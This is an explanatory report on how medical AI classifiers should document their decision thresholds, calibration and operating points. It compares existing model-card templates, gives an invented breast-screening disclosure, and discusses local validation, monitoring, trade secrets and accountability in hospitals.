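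The directive applies only to products placed on the market after 9 December, so the older rules will govern many systems that hospitals already use. A court can order disclosure only after the patient has suffered harm and started a claim. The doctor who used the system may first learn its threshold from the case documents.

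## Documentation and local testing that would let experts judge

If developers disclosed a product's threshold in advance, a doctor wouldn't have to learn it from documents in a lawsuit. Several groups have designed standard templates for documenting AI models, and some include a field for the threshold. But the completed templates mostly describe how a product performed for its developer, so a hospital also has to check whether the figures hold for its own patients and machines.

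### Five templates and what they leave out

The best-known documentation template is the model card. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) ask developers to state any decision thresholds and why they chose them. Ideally, a digital card would include a slider that shows performance at other thresholds. The template has no prompt for probability calibration. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) keeps the prompt about thresholds and their rationale. Automatic drafting could save developers work, but they would still need to record their reasons for choosing a threshold so that the language model could include them.

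Sendak, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users*, point out that a doctor who has just received an alert cannot tell from an AUC what to do. Yet the Model Facts label they designed has no section for the threshold or for calibration. The label's strength is that it includes the model's performance in the hospital's own population, and a hospital that adopts the model needs a new label.

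The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (2024) is the most thorough on calibration. In it, Collins, Moons and colleagues ask researchers to report how they identified any thresholds, which measures and plots they used to check calibration, whether they recalibrated the model, and why their sample of patients was large enough. But the checklist is for scientific papers, and Sendak and colleagues note that hospitals often use models without consulting the papers that describe them.

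The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include hospitals and AI companies, drafted a model card mainly for buyers and hospital AI committees. CHAI designed the card to help developers comply with the US disclosure rule that ends on 28 December (CHAI, 2024). The card has no field for a threshold or for probability calibration. CHAI's *Applied Model Card* page still offers it as a draft.

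A newer proposal, from a paper led by Isaac Kohane of Harvard Medical School, is a label for the values built into a system (announced in the University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?*). Testers would give the system cases in which values conflict, such as when a patient does not want the most effective treatment. The label would show whether the system's choices resemble those of patients, doctors or insurers. Basu (2026) notes in *The Value Sensitivity Gap* that no data yet existed to fill in such labels. For a classifier with calibrated scores and a fixed threshold, a developer can already state one important value, the ratio of harms that the threshold implies.

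| | Model card | Model Facts | TRIPOD+AI | CHAI card | Values label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main readers | Developers, buyers and the public | Clinicians | Readers of research papers | Buyers and hospital committees | Clinicians and patients |
| Threshold | Yes | No section | Yes | No field | No |
| Reason for it | Yes | No section | Yes | No field | Which way the system leans |
| Probability calibration | No | No section | Yes, with plots | No field | No |
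| Results at other thresholds | Ideally, with a slider | No section | Not requested | No field | No |
| Equipment | Yes | Location only | How researchers measured the inputs | Type of input data | No |
| When to revise | With each release | At each new site, and over time | Not applicable | After listed changes; buyers ask yearly | When the test cases age |

None of the five includes a field for who may change the setting. The American Medical Association's *AI Tool Evaluation Guide* (2025), written to help doctors read model cards, comes closer. It suggests asking how far clinicians can adjust a tool's "underlying clinical logic", and warns against a single headline figure that hides the trade-off between sensitivity and specificity. But it doesn't suggest asking what the threshold is.

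Documentation can have a field for the decision threshold without giving experts enough information to judge it. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) includes such a field in the cards in its public library, ATLAS. One card, *Detection of Acute or Subacute Hemorrhage on Noncontrast CT Head Scans* (Gibson, Georgescu and colleagues, 2026), describes a Siemens Healthineers prototype that looks for bleeding inside the skull. According to the card, the developers chose the threshold by maximising Youden's J on held-out data, then rescaled the scores so that the threshold falls at 0.5. A reader could easily mistake 0.5 for a 50% chance of bleeding, when it only marks the cut-off. The card doesn't give the resulting sensitivity or a reason for weighting the rates of missed bleeds and false alarms equally.

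### A specimen disclosure

A better disclosure could still be short. Here is an example for an invented breast-screening product. A second radiologist reads every mammogram the product flags, and no woman is recalled because of the flag alone. The developer set the threshold on one group of women and tested it on a different 25,000, of whom 200 had cancer.

| Line | Entry | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|
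| Threshold | Flags a scan if the calibrated risk of cancer is 1.0% or more | Clinician and committee |
| What a result means | About one flagged woman in 18 has cancer, and one unflagged woman in 1,090 | Clinician |
| Operating point | Sensitivity 90% (95% confidence interval 85% to 94%), specificity 87.6% | Clinician and committee |
| Reason and cost ratio | A panel of radiologists and patients judged one missed cancer to be as bad as 99 unnecessary second readings | Committee |
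| Data used to set it | 24,000 scans from two programmes, 2023–2024; 192 cancers; women aged 50 to 69 | Committee |
| Calibration plot | Average predicted risk in four groups: 0.05%, 0.7%, 1.4%, 8.0%. Observed: 0.05%, 0.7%, 1.4%, 8.2% | Committee; clinician if the screen shows percentages |
| Equipment covered | Two named models of machine, with software versions | Committee; clinician if a scan comes from any other machine |
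| Who may change the setting | The screening programme's committee, between 0.5% and 2.0%. Individual readers can't change it | Clinician and committee |
| Events that require a recheck | A product update; a new machine or machine software; a change in who is invited; a flag rate outside 11% to 15% over 1,100 scans; an unusual run of missed cancers | Committee; clinician, to know what to report |

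The committee also needs the results at other thresholds, all from the same 25,000 women.

| Threshold | Cost ratio | Flags | Cancers found | False alarms | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 199 | 4,750 (19%) | 190 | 4,560 | 95% | 81.6% |
| 1.0% (default) | 99 | 3,250 (13%) | 180 | 3,070 | 90% | 87.6% |
| 2.0% | 49 | 2,000 (8%) | 163 | 1,837 | 81.5% | 92.6% |

Lowering the threshold from the default of 1.0% to 0.5% finds 10 more cancers but adds 1,490 unnecessary second readings, or 149 for each additional cancer found. Raising it from 1.0% to 2.0% avoids 1,233 unnecessary readings but misses 17 more cancers, or about 73 readings avoided for each additional cancer missed. A committee that would accept 100 unnecessary readings to find one more cancer should therefore keep the default, while one that would accept only 50 should choose 2.0%.

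Most lines are for the committee, because it judges the setting and the product, while the clinician judges one output at a time. The figure of one in 18 is an average over all flagged women. A radiologist who has already formed an opinion about a scan can use the operating point instead. A flag multiplies her estimate of the odds that the woman has cancer by about 7, and the absence of a flag divides it by about 9, provided her errors and the product's are unrelated. Software could do this arithmetic.

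The recheck line goes further than existing templates. CHAI recommends a new card when the instructions for use change, when someone discovers a new risk, when key metrics change significantly, or when the developer changes how it builds or trains the model. That list omits updates to a hospital's own mammography machines, although one such update in Aberdeen sharply raised the flag rate of an unchanged product.

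### Testing the product locally

Local validation starts with silent running, in which the product processes every new scan but the staff don't see its output. This prevents the output from influencing the diagnoses the hospital will later use to judge the product. The hospital first learns whether the product can read the hospital's files, and then how often it flags a scan.

The number of patients needed for each estimate comes from a standard formula:

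n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

Here n is the number of people needed to estimate an expected share p with a 95% confidence interval of about ±d. To estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 percentage points, the hospital needs 1.96² × 0.90 × 0.10 / 0.05², or about 138 women with cancer. The table applies the formula to the specimen product, where 0.8% of the women screened have cancer.

| What the hospital wants to know | Margin (points) | People needed | Scans needed |
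|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate, about 13% | 2 | 1,100 screened | 1,100 |
| Specificity, about 88% | 2 | 1,000 without cancer | 1,000 |
| Positive predictive value, about 5.5% | 2 | 500 flagged | 3,800 |
| Sensitivity, about 90% | 5 | 138 with cancer | 17,300 |
| Sensitivity, about 90% | 3 | 384 with cancer | 48,000 |

A programme that screens 20,000 women a year could measure its flag rate after three weeks. It would need more than ten months to collect 138 cancers, and then more time to find the cancers missed at screening. The flag rate is therefore the best early warning. If machines differ, the hospital needs about 1,100 scans from each.

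Local testing is much quicker where the disease is common. Aidoc, an imaging software company, describes on its website a comparison of its program for detecting bleeding inside the skull with one from a competitor, Viz.ai. In six weeks, one academic medical centre provided 1,192 CT scans, and 147 of the patients (12.3%) had a bleed. By the same formula, 147 cases are enough to estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 points.

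The next step is adjudication, in which experts decide which patients had the disease. They should do this without seeing the product's output, and should include some cases on which the product and the original reader agreed. In the comparison on Aidoc's website, radiologists adjudicated the scans on which the two programs disagreed. If the researchers accepted the result wherever the programs agreed, they would have counted a scan as healthy when both programs missed a bleed, and the reported 99.2% sensitivity of Aidoc's program could be too high.

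A screening programme can save time by testing the product on its archive, using 138 past cancers and about 1,000 scans from healthy women, and weighting the results to match its normal mix of patients. The archived scans must come from machines and software still in use. They should also include cancers that appeared between screening rounds, because a test limited to cancers that radiologists found can't show whether the product finds the ones they miss.

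The hospital can then choose its threshold. If the local flag rate differs greatly from the rate in the disclosure, the hospital should first find out why. The threshold may still be right if its patients are at higher risk than the women in the developer's test, but if one machine is shifting the scores, the threshold needs changing for that machine. A committee that wants to move the threshold should choose the new one using one set of cases and test it on another.

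After that, someone must approve the setting. Sendak and colleagues compare the body that should do this to a pharmacy committee, which approves medicines and reviews their side effects. Its record should include the product version, the threshold, the accepted ratio of harms, who approved the setting, who can switch the product off, and what staff should do when it flags someone.

Monitoring then continues for as long as the product is in use. Staff can check each machine's flag rate every few weeks, the positive predictive value every few months and missed cancers every year. If the limits for the flag rate are 11% to 15%, about one in 20 batches of 1,100 scans will fall outside them by chance even if nothing has changed. A single such batch is a reason to check the next one promptly, but not to change the threshold. The vendor can help, but it needs diagnoses from the hospital. Aidoc,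 for example, reports in CHAI's sample card that its team continuously monitors the program's specificity and the share of scans it marks as positive. Aidoc can count positive results on its own, but it can calculate specificity only if someone tells it which patients were healthy.

### Hospitals and registries that already do some of this

Duke University's health system in North Carolina follows much of this procedure for models it develops itself. *Accelerating health system innovation* describes how its innovation institute validates a model on past data and then on new patients before putting it into use with a Model Facts sheet. Managers, doctors and nurses formed a committee to monitor the programme for its sepsis model, Sepsis Watch, and users gave feedback in interviews, in group discussions and through the software itself.

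The label grew out of a near mistake. A team at Duke had built a model to estimate a patient's risk of dying in hospital, so that doctors could discuss the goals of care early. During planning, someone asked whether it could also be used to decide who should go to intensive care. That could have been dangerous because patients who receive life-saving treatment tend to survive, so the model might have learned to rate people who badly need intensive care as low-risk. *Prospective and External Evaluation of a Machine Learning Model* reports that the resulting one-page fact sheet warns against this use. The episode shows that writing instructions can expose an unsafe plan, but not that the sheet improved diagnoses. Duke also had an advantage over most purchasers because it had built the model and had access to all the scores.

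Registries make documents easier to find but don't test the products. ATLAS launched in November 2025, according to AuntMinnie's *RSNA expands ATLAS platform*, and held more than 230 cards for models and datasets by March 2026 (RSNA, 2026). CHAI's registry has 36 supporting organisations, including Kaiser Permanente and the Cleveland Clinic.

CHAI's sample card for Aidoc's program for detecting bleeding inside the skull gives buyers a sensitivity of 96.15% and a specificity of 94.83% on 220 cases, but no threshold. The percentages and their confidence intervals imply that 104 of the 220 patients had a bleed. AuntMinnie's *Using AI to detect brain hemorrhage on CT improves ED workflow* describes a test of an Aidoc program in an emergency department, where 3,017 patients had scans after the program's introduction.

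| | Card | Emergency department |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a bleed | 47% | 14.3% |
| Sensitivity | 96.2% | 87.2% |
| Specificity | 94.8% | 93.9% |
| Flags that were correct | 94% | About 70% |

The department's program missed about one bleed in eight, compared with one in 26 on the card. A higher threshold alone can't explain this, because it would have raised specificity, and specificity was slightly lower. The patients may have had bleeds that were harder to see, and the program may have been a different version. The share of correct flags was lower mostly because a smaller proportion of patients had a bleed. The hospital could have predicted that lower share from the card, but it could not have predicted the lower sensitivity without a local test.

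The time such a test takes depends mainly on how many scans radiologists reread. If a programme ran the specimen product on 138 archived cancers and 1,000 healthy scans, the product would miss about 14 of the cancers and flag about 124 of the healthy scans at the expected operating point. If two radiologists each reread the 138 scans where the product and the diagnosis disagreed, plus 200 others, they would need about 34 hours in all at three minutes a scan. Extracting the images and linking them to diagnoses could easily take longer, especially the first time.

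### Trade secrets

Developers may object that disclosure would give away their work. For the Duke white paper *Trust, but Verify*, Silcox, Rai and Sharma interviewed manufacturers, hospitals and investors. Manufacturers were reluctant to reveal their training data or the details of trained models, but generally shared summaries of both. Disputes over secrecy had not been a significant problem, although the researchers warn that some buyers may have been asking for too little information.

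Almost nothing in the specimen disclosure would help a competitor copy the product. A threshold has meaning only on the product's own scale, and a calibration plot doesn't reveal the model's weights. The data used to set the threshold may be confidential, but a hospital needs only a summary of the patients, sites and dates. Results at several thresholds show how good the product is. A company with a weak product might prefer to hide them, which gives buyers a reason to insist on seeing them.

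The harder problem is who decides what counts as secret. Mitchell and colleagues don't expect companies to reveal proprietary training techniques, and CHAI slides from 2026 say that vendors share as much as possible "without compromising IP". A vendor could interpret "IP" broadly and leave out the threshold. A template could prevent this by requiring the threshold and operating point and exempting only training data, code and weights. For riskier products, Silcox and colleagues suggest giving secret information to a trusted third party, such as the FDA, which could examine it on everyone's behalf.

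### Small hospitals

A stronger objection is that local testing burdens small hospitals. A clinic that screens 3,000 women a year sees about 24 with cancer, so it would need almost six years to collect 138 cases. If the product found 18 of the first 20, the confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from about 68% to 99%. That range includes the sensitivities of all three settings in the specimen, so the clinic could not use its own data to choose between them. Even the large health systems that Silcox and colleagues interviewed, some of which tested every algorithm locally, acknowledged that others lacked the resources to do so.

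Small samples can also make a local test misleading. Mikkelsen (2026), in *Deployment-Specific Benefit and Harm in Clinical Artificial Intelligence*, studied a technical correction for software that searches clinical notes. The correction helped some systems and harmed others, and published descriptions did not show which. A local check for telling them apart had a specificity of 33% with 10 documents and 97% with 75. These numbers don't carry over to diagnostic classifiers, which are a different kind of software, but a hospital that tests a product on a handful of cases runs a similar risk of being misled.

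The clinic can still do the easiest checks. On the first day it can compare its machines with the list in the disclosure, and within about five months it can estimate its flag rate. To estimate sensitivity, it could pool confirmed cases with other clinics that use the same machines and software. CHAI has proposed a national network of laboratories to test developers' claims. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI nutrition label is now open source* quotes Jesse Ehrenfeld, a former president of the American Medical Association, and Keith Woeltje, who consider the network about as feasible as building a "sandcastle on the beach during a category five hurricane". If the laboratories worked well, they could supply the sensitivity estimate that a small clinic can't produce, but they wouldn't detect a software update on the clinic's own machine, so the clinic would still have to monitor its flag rate.

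### Documents that nobody reads

American regulators justified repealing their disclosure rule partly by citing a lack of evidence that anyone had used the information. A long document would probably go unread on a busy ward. The clinicians and AI experts Mingels and colleagues interviewed wanted the information inside the software, where users could reach it at any time. One clinician suggested that doctors would remember a presentation better if they could use the model the same day.

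The specimen therefore includes only a few lines for clinicians to use at work. The meaning of a flag and the operating point could appear beside each result, along with a warning if the scan comes from an untested machine. The committee needs the rest and has a reason to read it, since it can't sensibly sign off a threshold without knowing what the threshold does.

It is still unclear whether this would work. Sendak and colleagues cite the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who argues that people must be able to find, understand and judge information. They note that researchers have tested "Drug Facts" boxes, which summarise a medicine's benefits and harms, in several randomised trials, and they call for rigorous testing of their own label too. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *‘Model Facts’ v2 label for HTI-1 compliance* added fields to satisfy the American rule, but this doesn't show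 that clinicians understand them.

### Adjustable settings and shifting blame

If hospitals can change thresholds, two patients with the same scan may get different results in neighbouring towns. This is a good argument against letting each radiologist choose a personal setting, because colleagues would no longer know what a flag meant, but a weaker one against letting the whole programme choose. Even a single default doesn't guarantee equal treatment, since the same threshold can produce quite different operating points on different machines. Hospitals can at least make the differences visible by publishing their threshold and the reason for it.

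Changing the threshold locally may also take a product outside its approved use, unless the original assessment covered a range of thresholds. For the specimen product, that range could be 0.5% to 2.0%, and the software could reject any other setting. The slider that Mitchell and colleagues propose avoids this problem because it shows readers results at other thresholds without changing the one in use.

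The last objection is that disclosure can be used to shift blame. Hatherley (2024), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, makes this argument about telling patients that a doctor has used AI. Hospitals and developers might treat the disclosure as a substitute for making the system safe, and expect patients to accept risks that someone should have removed. The same could happen to clinicians if a developer listed an untested machine under "limitations", the hospital installed the product anyway, and both later said that the radiologist had been warned.

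Hospitals can guard against this by assigning each line of the disclosure to someone with the power to act on it. The radiologist is responsible for how she reads a scan and uses the flag. She can't replace the machine or change the threshold, so warnings about either should go to the committee, which can keep the product off that machine until someone has tested it. If a patient has cancer but her score falls just below the 1.0% threshold, the sign-off record shows who chose that figure and why, so the patient can challenge their reasons as well as the radiologist's reading.
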